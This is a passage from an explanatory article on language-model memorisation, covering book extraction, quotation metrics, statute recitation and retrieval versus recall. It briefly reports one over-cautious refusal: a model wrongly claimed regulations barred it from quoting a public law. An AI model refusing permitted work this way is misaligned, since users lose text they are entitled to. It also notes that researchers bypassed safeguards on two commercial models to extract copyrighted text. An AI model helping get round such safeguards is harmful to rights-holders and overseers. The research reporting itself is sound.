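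Cooper and colleagues used two kinds of control to check that these matches reflect memorisation. They ran the test on Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the model reproduced only widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. They also tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the threshold. Apart from these, the most probable continuation among about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion.

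These odds suggest that the 0.1% threshold misses a lot of memorised text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* sets a separate threshold for each book by testing a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations of older material that the model might have memorised. For Llama 3.1 70B, the highest probability for any remaining passage was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. If a passage in the older book is more probable than that, the author's style alone is unlikely to explain it.

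By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model had at least a 95% chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, reaching a 95% chance of producing it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it is both more probable than comparable unseen text and obtainable within a realistic number of attempts.

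A few books are very easy to extract. Starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. The software used beam search, which keeps several probable continuations at each step instead of one, and added chapter headings when the model would otherwise have stopped. The output scored 0.992 for word-by-word similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

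### What exact matching misses

A single extra space can make a copied passage fail an exact-match test. In their March 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token insertions, deletions or replacements in a 50-token continuation. Accounting for these edits is difficult because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even two replacements allow more than a trillion versions.

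Estimating the total probability of all these versions by sampling might take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The new method instead uses beam search, keeping the 20 most probable partial continuations that the sampling rules allow at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The total is a lower bound because the search can miss some versions.

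| | Greedy decoding | Probabilistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

*Share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data that researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B.*

The standard exact test finds less than a quarter of what the near-verbatim probabilistic test finds. Rates on newer Wikipedia articles stayed near zero, so the looser test's acceptance of more guesses doesn't fully explain the difference.

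The gap was also large for *The Great Gatsby*. With Llama 2 70B, the method found 1,606 passages that the exact probabilistic test had missed, and the exact wording of 80.3% of them had a probability of zero. The sampling method allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a passage has zero probability if any of its tokens falls outside those 40, even when a nearly identical version is likely. In one case, the difference was a space after a dash, and the near-verbatim versions had a combined probability of about 78%. With the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the method found only 76 passages that the exact test had missed, so exact tests can understate the effect of model size.

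A near-verbatim match can still contain a factual error, because a single edit could change a year or a name. Someone using the passage to answer a question would have to check those details separately.

### Commercial chatbots

The book experiments used models that only continue a text, whereas developers train chatbots to follow instructions and often to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The only text they supplied from each book was its opening sentence or two. They asked the model to continue it exactly, then kept asking for more.

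When asked to continue the first Harry Potter book, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of it nearly word for word. To calculate these percentages, the researchers joined matching stretches separated by small gaps and counted only blocks with at least 100 matching words in the same order as in the book. The longest blocks had 9,070 words for Gemini and 6,337 for Grok. The researchers had to bypass safeguards for the other two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

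Most experiments on the 11 in-copyright books gave recall of 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. A small share of a long book can still be a lot of text, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ends. None of the models could continue even its opening.

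The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. A model with low recall may still have memorised a book. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that text a model doesn't normally output can remain stored in its weights.

When a continuation stopped matching the book, it often kept the same plot, themes and character names. A reader without the book to hand could easily mistake such a passage for a quotation.

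### From opening words to questions

All these tests give the model the opening words of the text, but a question does not. A model asked where the director of *Big Stone Gap* lives has to write the beginning of a suitable passage itself. The standard test doesn't measure the "fuzzy memorization" that RECITE relies on. A model could continue a passage perfectly after its first sentence but fail to recite it in response to a question. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar effect in their tests, where some memorised text appears only if the prompt is long enough.

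If a model happens to write the right opening, that opening can prompt it to recite the rest. In the Harry Potter experiment, the software passed only the latest 3,000 tokens back to the model, so the supplied opening soon dropped out of the prompt and the model was continuing text it had generated itself. But a model can also begin a recitation with a plausible sentence that appears in no document, and then there may be no memorised text to continue.

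RECITE's prompts name Wikipedia as the source, but a model usually can't reproduce a Wikipedia passage word for word, even when given its real opening. Given the opening, OLMo 2 32B had at least a 0.1% chance of producing a near-verbatim continuation for only 2.57% of the passages tested. A larger model might do better, as might a model reciting a much-copied article, but a typical recited "Wikipedia paragraph" is probably not a copy of a real one.

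Sampling makes exact copies even rarer. If a model has the right opening and gives each correct token of a 100-token paragraph a probability of 0.99, about 37% of sampled recitations would match exactly. At 0.9 per token, about one in 38,000 would. The version of RECITE with passage hints writes each passage with greedy decoding, which should make an exact copy more likely if the model has memorised the paragraph that the hint points to.

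The experiments with lists of recalled facts suggest that a recitation can help even when it isn't an exact copy. Extraction tests can't measure how accurate a recitation's facts are when the model has only a question or a title to work from.

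## How accurate is a passage recited on request?

A passage recited in answer to a question usually reads like an encyclopaedia entry, but its details can be wrong. Asking the model to quote a source makes it copy slightly more text, and training makes it copy much more, but neither makes the passage reliable. Statutes allow the strictest test because each provision has an official wording. In a 2026 test on German law, the best models came close to that wording, but most were far from it.

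### Four home cities for one band

When the RECITE researchers asked UL2 whether the bands Local H and For Against are both from the United States, it recited a sentence about each. Sun and colleagues print four of its attempts:

| Attempt | Local H | For Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Diego | Los Angeles |
| 2 | Los Angeles | Phoenix |
| 3 | Austin | Nashville |
| 4 | Chicago | New York City |

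Local H comes from Zion, Illinois, a small city north of Chicago, so only the fourth attempt is close. For Against comes from Lincoln, Nebraska, so all four attempts are wrong.

All eight sentences follow the same pattern, as in "Local H is an American rock band from Austin, Texas". Thousands of Wikipedia articles open this way, so a model can write most of the sentence without having memorised anything about the band. But the city depends on a fact specific to that band. If the model has stored that fact weakly or not at all, it spreads probability over many cities that bands often come from, and sampling picks a different one each time.

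A reader who saw only one of these recitations would have no reason to doubt it. Greedy decoding would hide the model's uncertainty by printing the same city every time. Sampling several recitations and comparing their details is therefore an easy way to find errors. Agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

The Heisenberg passage with the invented assistant is also one of four. Another wrongly derives the uncertainty principle from special relativity instead of quantum mechanics. A third describes the principle correctly but never mentions Heisenberg. The question asked for the physicist's name, which the first passage gives despite its false date and invented assistant. An evaluation that only checks for the name would therefore score that passage above the accurate one.

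Correct answers can also come with false details. The recitation that correctly dates American daylight saving time to 1918 attributes it to the National Defense Act of 1916, a law about the army, instead of the Standard Time Act of 1918. In another sample, Britain repeals and reintroduces daylight saving in the same month, May 1919. Two recitations about *Big Stone Gap* differ on whether its director had a co-writer.

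These errors matter a great deal to someone who wants to use the passage as a source, though they may not matter to someone who wants only the short answer. The researchers printed these samples as illustrations, so the samples show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

### Asking for a quotation

A model that has memorised some of Wikipedia may only need to be told to use that text. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tried adding a short instruction to each question, such as "Answer according to Wikipedia." The idea comes from journalism, where reporters write "according to" before naming a source.

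For questions with short answers, the model gave the answer first and then an explanation, the reverse of RECITE's order. The researchers measured how much of the explanation came from Wikipedia. Because the model answered before it wrote the explanation, any gain in accuracy must come from the instruction itself.

To measure copying, they introduced the QUIP-Score, short for "quoted information precision". Software cuts a text Y into every possible sequence of 25 characters, or about five words, and looks each one up in a collection C:

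QUIP(Y; C) = (number of sequences in Y that occur in C) / (number of sequences in Y)

The sequences overlap, with one starting at each character. To make the lookup fast, the software stores Wikipedia in a compact index that returns only yes or no for each sequence. An ordinary table of counts for every sequence would have needed roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory. The index can't show which article a sequence came from, and a difference in capitals or spacing prevents a match.

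A thousand complete Wikipedia pages averaged 99.9% on this measure, while a thousand documents from the Pile, a public training collection, averaged 17.0% because ordinary text shares many stock phrases with Wikipedia. An explanation that scores 33% contains about twice as much matching text as the average Pile document, but some of the difference may come from writing about encyclopaedic subjects.

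Weller and colleagues also checked 200 answers to Natural Questions by hand, 50 from each quarter of the scale:

| QUIP-Score | All or nearly all quotation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 0% | 20% |
| 25–50% | 0% | 22% |
| 50–75% | 20% | 12% |
| 75–100% | 52% | 6% |

The fall from 20% to 6% is only from ten answers to three, so the exact rates are uncertain. It also doesn't show that quoting prevents errors. The same study found that models quote more when the people or things in a question often appear together in the training data. Models are also more accurate on such subjects, so this frequency could explain both the quotations and the correct answers.

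The wording of the instruction made a clear difference. These are some of the results for ChatGPT on Natural Questions:

| Instruction added to the question | QUIP-Score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| Go to Wikipedia and find direct quotes | 32.9 | 31.7 |
| "Here's a direct quote" from Wikipedia | 33.8 | 27.6 |
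| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 |

*In per cent; most of the instructions are shortened here.*

Asking for an answer "according to Wikipedia" raised both measures by less than two points. The Reddit instruction lowered the QUIP-Score, which suggests the model responded to the meaning of the instruction and not just to the extra words.

The two instructions that demanded direct quotes produced less quotation than the instruction to use attributable information, and both lowered accuracy. Announcing a quote did little to make the model quote, and it cut exact match by more than five points on Natural Questions and by nearly eight on TriviaQA, from 77.8% to 70.1%. The announcement ends with a colon just where the answer should begin, so the model may have started a Wikipedia-like sentence instead of giving a name or a date.

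The instruction to use attributable information also increased quotation in several other models, though the smaller ones in the study quoted no more with it, or quoted less. Training to follow instructions also mattered. Google's FLAN-T5, which has such training, quoted about twice as much with the instruction as without it, while a version of T5 without the training hardly changed.

The method also works for sources other than Wikipedia. When ChatGPT was asked to answer according to the US tax code, its QUIP-Score against the code rose from 4.4% to 13.3%, and its accuracy on tax cases rose from 52% to 55%. About 87% of the sequences in its answers still didn't appear in the code, but some of them would have described the facts of the case, which no statute contains.

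### What the score misses

The QUIP-Score measures copying, so a passage can score highly and still contain a serious error. A text of 1,024 characters, or about 200 words, has 1,000 overlapping sequences of 25 characters. Suppose a model copies such a passage from Wikipedia perfectly, except for one digit in the middle that turns 1927 into 1937. Only the 25 sequences that include this digit can fail to match, so the passage scores at least 97.5%.

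More generally, replacing k characters in a row spoils at most k + 24 sequences. A wrong ten-letter name elsewhere in the same passage would spoil up to 34 more, leaving a score of at least 94.1%, which is well inside the highest range in the hallucination table.

A sentence can score well even if nobody has written it before. UL2's false statement "Local H is a rock band from Los Angeles, California." has 52 characters and so 28 sequences. The part after the band's name contains 21 of them, and it has very probably appeared in an article about another band, so the false sentence would score 75%. Replacing "Los Angeles, California" with the correct "Zion, Illinois" could bring the score close to zero, because few other bands come from Zion and Wikipedia may describe Local H in slightly different words.

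Real quotations can also be irrelevant. In one trivia question, a version of the open model GPT-J had to complete the Smokey Bear slogan "Only you can prevent forest fires" from its first three words. When told to rely on Wikipedia, it answered "Only you can remember" and explained that memory lets people recall past experiences. More of this explanation matched Wikipedia than the one it gave without the instruction, but both answers were wrong.

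Weller and colleagues describe the score as a lower bound on how much a text relies on its source, because it misses accurate paraphrases. That is fair as a description of copying, but the score can overstate or understate how accurate a text is.

### Training a model to quote

If an instruction has only a small effect on quoting, training may have a larger one. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used the QUIP-Score to train models to quote more, a method they call Quote-Tuning. It needs no human ratings:

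1. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions.
2. Software scores every answer against Wikipedia and looks for two answers of similar length, one of which quotes clearly more than the other. If several pairs qualify, it takes the one with the highest average score, and if none does, it drops the question.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the answer with more quotation and less likely to write the other.

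The third step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from pairs. For a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training tries to reduce

−log σ( β × [ log(p(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x)) − log(p(y₂ | x) / p₀(y₂ | x)) ] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far p may drift from p₀. The quantity falls when p gives y₁ a higher probability than p₀ does and y₂ a lower one.

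Zhang and colleagues preferred to train on the model's own answers rather than directly on Wikipedia paragraphs, because this kind of training works better on text the model would write anyway and because quotations inside an answer already fit the question. For the task of continuing Wikipedia passages, they also tried training on the paragraphs directly. This raised the QUIP-Score of Llama 2 7B from 25.7% to 29.1%, whereas Quote-Tuning raised it to 59.2%.

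For answering questions, they used the chat version of the same model:

| Method | Natural Questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9 | 26.8 |
| Instruction to use Wikipedia | 36.2 | 28.0 |
| Best of 32 answers by QUIP-Score | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5 | 41.4 |

*QUIP-Score, in per cent. The model had no training on the Reddit questions.*

In the published example, the original model wrongly ranks LeBron James first for most valuable player awards in American professional basketball, followed by Bill Russell with five. It credits James with "4 championships" but doesn't give his number of awards. After training, the model correctly names Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, in a sentence that largely matches Wikipedia.

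The model also became more truthful overall. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The share that were informative fell from 92.0% to 89.5% because the model declined to answer slightly more often. Its scores on four tests of general ability, including one of school mathematics, fell by between 0.7 and 1.6 points. These losses are small, but the gain in truthfulness is also modest for such a large increase in quotation.

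The text-completion results suggest why. The model continued a Wikipedia passage from its first 32 tokens, and the researchers compared its output with the real continuation using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Quote-Tuning more than doubled the QUIP-Score but raised ROUGE-L only from 21.8 to 23.1. The trained model wrote far more text that occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, but it was barely better at reproducing the passage it was given to continue.

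We would expect this from the reward. A sentence gets the same reward whether its phrases come from the right article or from five unrelated ones, and a false sentence made of stock phrases can score higher than a true one worded in a new way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones. Long quotes would be much more useful to a reader because they give the model less room to join true fragments into a false claim.

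### Reciting a law from its number

Most questions have no single correct passage, so it is hard to judge how accurate a whole recitation is. Statutes don't have this problem because a law and a section number identify one text, and anyone can compare the recitation with the official version. Like RECITE's passage hints, such a reference identifies the text without revealing any of its words.

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, tested 32 models on 200 provisions of German law. Half were the provisions cited most often in solutions to a set of law exam cases, and half were those that appear in the most court decisions. Each model received only an identifier, such as § 154 of the code for administrative courts, and a request for the exact wording, with no search and no legal case to work on.

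They scored the recitations by ROUGE-L. If a recitation has n words, the official text has m, and the longest shared series has s, the score is

F = 2PR / (P + R), where P = s/n and R = s/m

They multiplied this by 100 and averaged it over the provisions. Some of the results were:

| Model | Exam provisions | Provisions courts cite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 |
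| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.7 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 |

Only these first four models scored above 50 on the exam provisions, and half of the 32 models scored below 21. Claude Opus 5 was the only model run inside an agent program, which has its own instructions, but the logs show that it had access only to the prompt.

General ability doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Mistral Large scored 16 on a public index of overall capability and GPT-5 mini scored 26, yet Mistral Large recited the law far more closely. Most of the stronger models also did worse on the provisions that courts cite most, which is surprising if repetition helps memorisation. This is possibly because judgments often give a section's number without printing its text, so a provision can be cited often but quoted much less.

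A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model misstated the law. The model was instructed to give the most detailed summary it could if it couldn't reproduce the text, and an accurate summary in different wording gets little credit. The official texts also came from a copy made in February 2026, so a model that had learned an older version would lose points.

High scores are ambiguous too. Suppose a model recites a 100-word provision with one mistake, writing that an authority "must" do something instead of "may". The shared series has 99 words, so the score is 99. If the model had recited all 100 words correctly but added 100 words from the next section, P would be 0.5 and R would be 1, for a score of about 67. The mistake that changes a legal duty lowers the score by one point, while the added text lowers it by 33.

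An earlier test, *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covered Chinese law in more detail. It divided every available version of all 306 national statutes into articles, paragraphs and subparagraphs, giving 64,849 entries. Each request named the law, the date of the version and the exact place in it, because Chinese judgments often have to cite the law that precisely.

The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and better ones have since replaced them. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro recited best, with a ROUGE-L of 55.5. Its recitations differed from the official text by an average of about 48 inserted, deleted or replaced characters. GPT-4o scored 1.8 out of 100 on a measure of matching word sequences, but 59.2 on one that compares meaning. It often seems to have paraphrased provisions, although the prompt asked for the original text.

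The models recited undivided articles much better than articles with several paragraphs. The drop was clearest when Xu and colleagues reversed the task, giving the models the text and asking for its number. Doubao did best, finding the right article 58.8% of the time. Averaged over the models, paragraph-level accuracy was only about a third of article-level accuracy.

The way Chinese laws are printed probably contributes to this. Articles and subparagraphs have numbers, but paragraphs, the level between them, do not, so a lawyer finds the third paragraph by counting. An article can appear many times in a model's training data without the words "paragraph 3" ever appearing next to the text they refer to. The RECITE paper reports a similar problem with Wikipedia's section titles.

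Locating a passage and reciting it were partly separate abilities. DeepSeek-R1 was better than Doubao at finding the exact paragraph, but clearly worse at reciting. A correct reference is therefore only limited evidence that the quotation next to it is correct.

### How a recited law goes wrong

Xu and colleagues went through DeepSeek-R1's recitations and sorted the mistakes. They give examples of each kind rather than counts:

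| Error | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Extra text | For Article 63 of the road traffic law, it wrote all of Article 62 first |
| Rewording | In the patent law, it replaced "procedures, time limits" with "specific measures" |
| Mixed provisions | After the correct text of Article 45 of the advertising law, it added fines from Article 64 |
| Invention | For an article on permanent residents, it wrote a rule about people stranded by disasters or equipment failure |
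| Wrong place | Asked for the third paragraph of an article, it gave the fourth |
| Wrong version | It gave the text of an older law for a request dated 2017 |
| Refusal | It said that regulations prevented it from quoting a public law |

When the model refuses, the user knows that the text is missing. The other errors all produce text that reads like law. In most cases the model was quoting a real statute, so the error is harder to notice than an invented statute would be.

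The mixed provisions are especially misleading. Article 45 of the advertising law says that managers of public places and online platforms must stop illegal advertisements that they know about or should know about. The model recited this correctly but then added fines, which make the article seem to set the penalty as well. In a recitation from the criminal procedure law, the model again began with the correct text and then added altered pieces of another article. The recited version sends certain seized property to the court instead of to the state treasury, as the real law requires.

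Small changes like these matter more in law than in most writing, because courts attach consequences to individual words. Replacing "may" with "must" in a statute removes an official's discretion, and a changed deadline can decide whether someone can still appeal. The rewording in the patent law is perhaps harmless in most cases, but the original makes clear that the government also sets the time limits for a security review, which might matter to an applicant waiting for the result of one.

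A model can recite a law word for word and still give the wrong version. When China revised its administrative litigation law in 2014, the old Article 11 became Article 12, and a different provision became Article 11. A model trained on both versions could accurately recite either text as "Article 11", but which one applies depends on the date of the case.

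## When is it better to look the text up?

Looking a text up is usually better when the subject is obscure, the facts change or the exact wording matters. It also brings in evidence from outside the model, which can expose the model's mistakes. Memory works well for famous subjects, where a poor search result can spoil an answer that the model would have got right. The amount of computation depends mainly on how much text the model has to write or read.

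### Rare facts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right, barely more than a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights, which got 15%. Larger models did better than smaller ones mostly on popular subjects.

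The researchers then gave GPT-3 the top passage from a Wikipedia search:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Search changed 17% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved passage contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions in the first group but only 14% in the second, so bad search results caused most of the new errors. GenRead, in which the model writes its own background document, also helped GPT-3 but still did poorly on unpopular subjects.

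Newer models know far more, but they still recall less about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 600 subjects. The model recalled 24% of the reference facts about the least popular group and 39% about the most popular, while 75% to 79% of its statements were correct across the groups. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that when models miss obscure facts, they have often stored them but fail to recall them.

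A famous subject can also have obscure details. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), page views predicted fairly well whether models knew a subject (a correlation of 0.77 on 78 questions). But a subject's prominence helped models much less with its founding date than with its name. Apparently, a model learns a fact only if that fact itself appears often enough in the training data.

For *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopaedia articles from memory. In a sample of articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the statements, contradicted 1.2% and was insufficient to judge 30.5%. For subjects without a Wikipedia page, a web search left 41.8% of the statements unsettled. *LLMpedia* attributes this to missing evidence rather than hallucination. Missing evidence may be part of the explanation, but a search is also unlikely to find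 a page that contradicts an invented detail about an obscure subject.

### Searching the training data

Search can help a model even when it finds only text the model has already trained on. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built one search index from text kept out of training and another from text the models had trained on. Before answering, each model received the five best passages from an index.

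For models with at least 728 million weights, searching the text they were trained on gave 72–92% of the gain from searching unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest for models with little training and generally shrank towards zero as training increased. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model relevant text again. Recitation tries to do this without a search index, so a model that could always recite the right training passage might get much of the benefit from memory.

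These gains are in perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives every character of the correct answer a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and lower is better. Singh and colleagues fitted this formula:

perplexity = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

P(N, D) is the perplexity without search. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and R is the number of tokens in the index, all in billions. The experiments determine the other values. For Natural Questions, δ is about 0.60 and ζ is about 0.26. A model with a tenth of the weights and the same training per weight therefore gains about four times as much from search (10^0.60). Ten times as much training per weight cuts the gain by almost half. In the fits, these effects had the same directions on seven of the nine question sets.

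A small index was enough for most of the gain. Searching an index with one token per model weight typically achieved 91% of the largest improvement the researchers observed, and making the index up to twenty times larger added little.

When the researchers measured accuracy instead, the result reversed. Larger models with more training gained more from search on all six sets of multiple-choice questions in that analysis. This is possible because a passage can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable. Suppose it raises the right answer's probability from 1% to 5% while a wrong answer stays at 20%. Perplexity improves a lot, but the model still chooses the wrong answer.

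The accuracy analysis leaves out Natural Questions and SimpleQA because the models' scores on them hardly varied. So it can't show which models gain most on the short factual questions that recitation is mainly used for. Mallen and colleagues had found the clearest gains on such questions in smaller models.

Singh and colleagues also estimated how much extra training a search index could replace. For Natural Questions, one token in the index was worth 0.23 training tokens when a model had been trained on about one token per weight, and nearly 14 when it had been trained on about a hundred. The figure rose because further training was achieving so little by then that search could easily match it, so the rise doesn't mean that search became more useful in absolute terms.

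Search often helped by supplying a single date or number. One model answered that Australia elected its first prime minister in 1977, but with search it gave the correct year, 1901. For school mathematics problems, search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which rarely helped. These models are all small by current standards, and the researchers used one fixed search method, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

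### Old versions of a page

A model can't recite anything written after its training cutoff, and it may recite a page as it stood years before the cutoff.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They defined each model's effective cutoff as the month whose text had the lowest perplexity. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

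They traced the gap to two causes:

- Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even its new releases contain many old pages. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.
- Software that removes duplicates misses many of them, sometimes because two copies differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions can therefore appear several times, while the newest copy usually appears once.

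Leaving Wikipedia's own website out of the training data doesn't solve the problem. The developers of one Falcon model did so, but other websites had copied the articles, and the model matched versions from around January 2020.

Models trained on the Pile matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia much more closely, because the Pile's creators had deliberately included that copy three times. Removing duplicates can reduce verbatim copying, as the extraction experiments showed, but here it also moved the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia to an earlier date.

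The method finds the version whose wording is most familiar to a model on average, so it can't show which version of a particular fact the model will give. News articles were less of a problem. The effective cutoff for *New York Times* articles matched the end of the training data, presumably because newspapers publish new articles rather than revising old ones.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) also found that a model's actual cutoff is hard to determine, even when its developer states a single date. According to the paper, a user could receive outdated medical advice without noticing. A wrong answer about a recent event may have once been true, or the model may have made it up. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of error and found both in six open models.

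Models can also favour newer text. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about current and older medical guidelines, naming the year. The models' accuracy on the older guidelines was only 25–54% of their accuracy on the current ones. As with the Chinese statutes, naming a version in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model recalls that version.

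A retrieved page can be out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated passages in the prompt made models revert to old answers. Augenstein reports that documents change a model's answer less readily for facts that change regularly than for facts that never do, so up-to-date passages may also have less effect where they are most needed. But a reader can often check the date of a retrieved page, while a recitation has no reliable date, even if the model writes one.

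Retrieval is better when exact wording matters. Software can show the reader the stored text directly, so the model can't alter it. Even the best models in the German law test made changes when they recited provisions from memory.

### Errors that repeat

A model's recitations all come from the same weights, so 20 recitations are not 20 independent sources. Suppose a model has learned a wrong date and writes it in 70% of its recitations, with the right date in the other 30%. If the answer is chosen by a vote over 20 recitations, the wrong date wins an outright majority about 95% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely than relying on a single recitation.

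A retrieved document can break this pattern when its errors come from a different source than the model's. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that several retrieved copies may derive from one article, just as several generated accounts may repeat one memorised error. The model may also have learned its mistake from the page that the search finds. If someone uses Wikipedia to check a model trained on it, agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right than it seems.

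### When a recitation contradicts a document

One way to combine recitation and retrieval is to give the model both a recited passage and a retrieved one. This works badly if the model always follows the recited one.

Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested this on questions where only one of the two passages, the model's own or the retrieved one, led to the correct answer. The passages were about 100 words long and appeared in random order. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when its own passage was the right one and 17.7% when the retrieved passage was. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also favoured their own passages, and the preference extended to passages written by other models.

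GPT-4's preference for its own passage isn't unreasonable, because that passage was right in 1,120 of these 1,883 conflicts. GPT-4 would have scored 59.5% if it had always followed its own passage. Its actual score works out at about 61.5%, so also having the retrieved passage added only about two percentage points. These conflicts made up about 15% of the test questions.

The preference for generated text seems to be partly due to its wording being closer to the question. On the trivia questions where the generated passage was wrong, its word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the retrieved passage. The preference was generally stronger when this difference was larger. A model writing for a specific question can repeat its phrasing and state an answer outright, whereas a real article may use other words and leave the reader to infer the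 answer.

Whether a passage is complete also affects which one the model follows. Search systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, while a model writes a complete passage. When only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 followed its own complete passage about seven times as often as the retrieved one. The ratio fell to about three when the researchers cut the generated passage out of a longer text. Whether the cut came at the end of a sentence made little difference, so a missing part of the explanation seems to matter more than a broken sentence.

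The model's prior belief explains much less. Tan and colleagues chose questions where GPT-3.5 gave one answer with no passage, another with a passage it had written and a third with a retrieved passage. With both passages in the prompt, it gave its original answer 0.9% of the time and the answer from its own passage 67.8% of the time. The model apparently treats a passage it has written much like a document.

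Memory that the model hasn't written out is easier to override. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ten languages, with reasoning switched off. On questions about people, places and works, the models kept a correct answer only 13.4% of the time when a passage contradicted it. They accepted a correction to a wrong answer 81.0% of the time. On questions that required reasoning, they kept the correct answer 28.4% of the time. Together with Tan and colleagues' results, this suggests that reciting a false belief first could make it harder for a retrieved document to correct.

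The order of the passages probably matters too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models favoured whichever evidence came earlier in the prompt. A system that recites before it searches would therefore give the recitation an extra advantage.

Other evidence suggests the preference depends on the task. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), models scored passages from 1 to 5. With an ordinary prompt, GPT and Llama models gave their own writing higher scores. When the prompt stressed whether a passage was suitable for answering the question, GPT showed no significant preference for model-written text, although Llama still favoured its own on Natural Questions. But the models scored passages one at a time and didn't have to choose between two that disagreed.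 Augenstein warns that artificial tests exaggerate such effects, because direct conflicts are rare in text from real searches.

When a model's memory and a retrieved document disagree, a fixed rule to trust one or the other won't work. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives two cases in which systems faithfully repeated retrieved pages that were a forum joke and a satirical article. It also found that the size of the disagreement between memory and document was the same whether the model was right or wrong. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) instead estimates how well the model can answer alone, from 0 to 1, and suggests trusting memory when the estimate is above 0.7. This seems more sensible, but it won't catch a model that is confidently wrong. It would also help to label each passage as recited or retrieved, so that the model or a reader can see which text somebody actually published.

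### The usual answer to an unusual question

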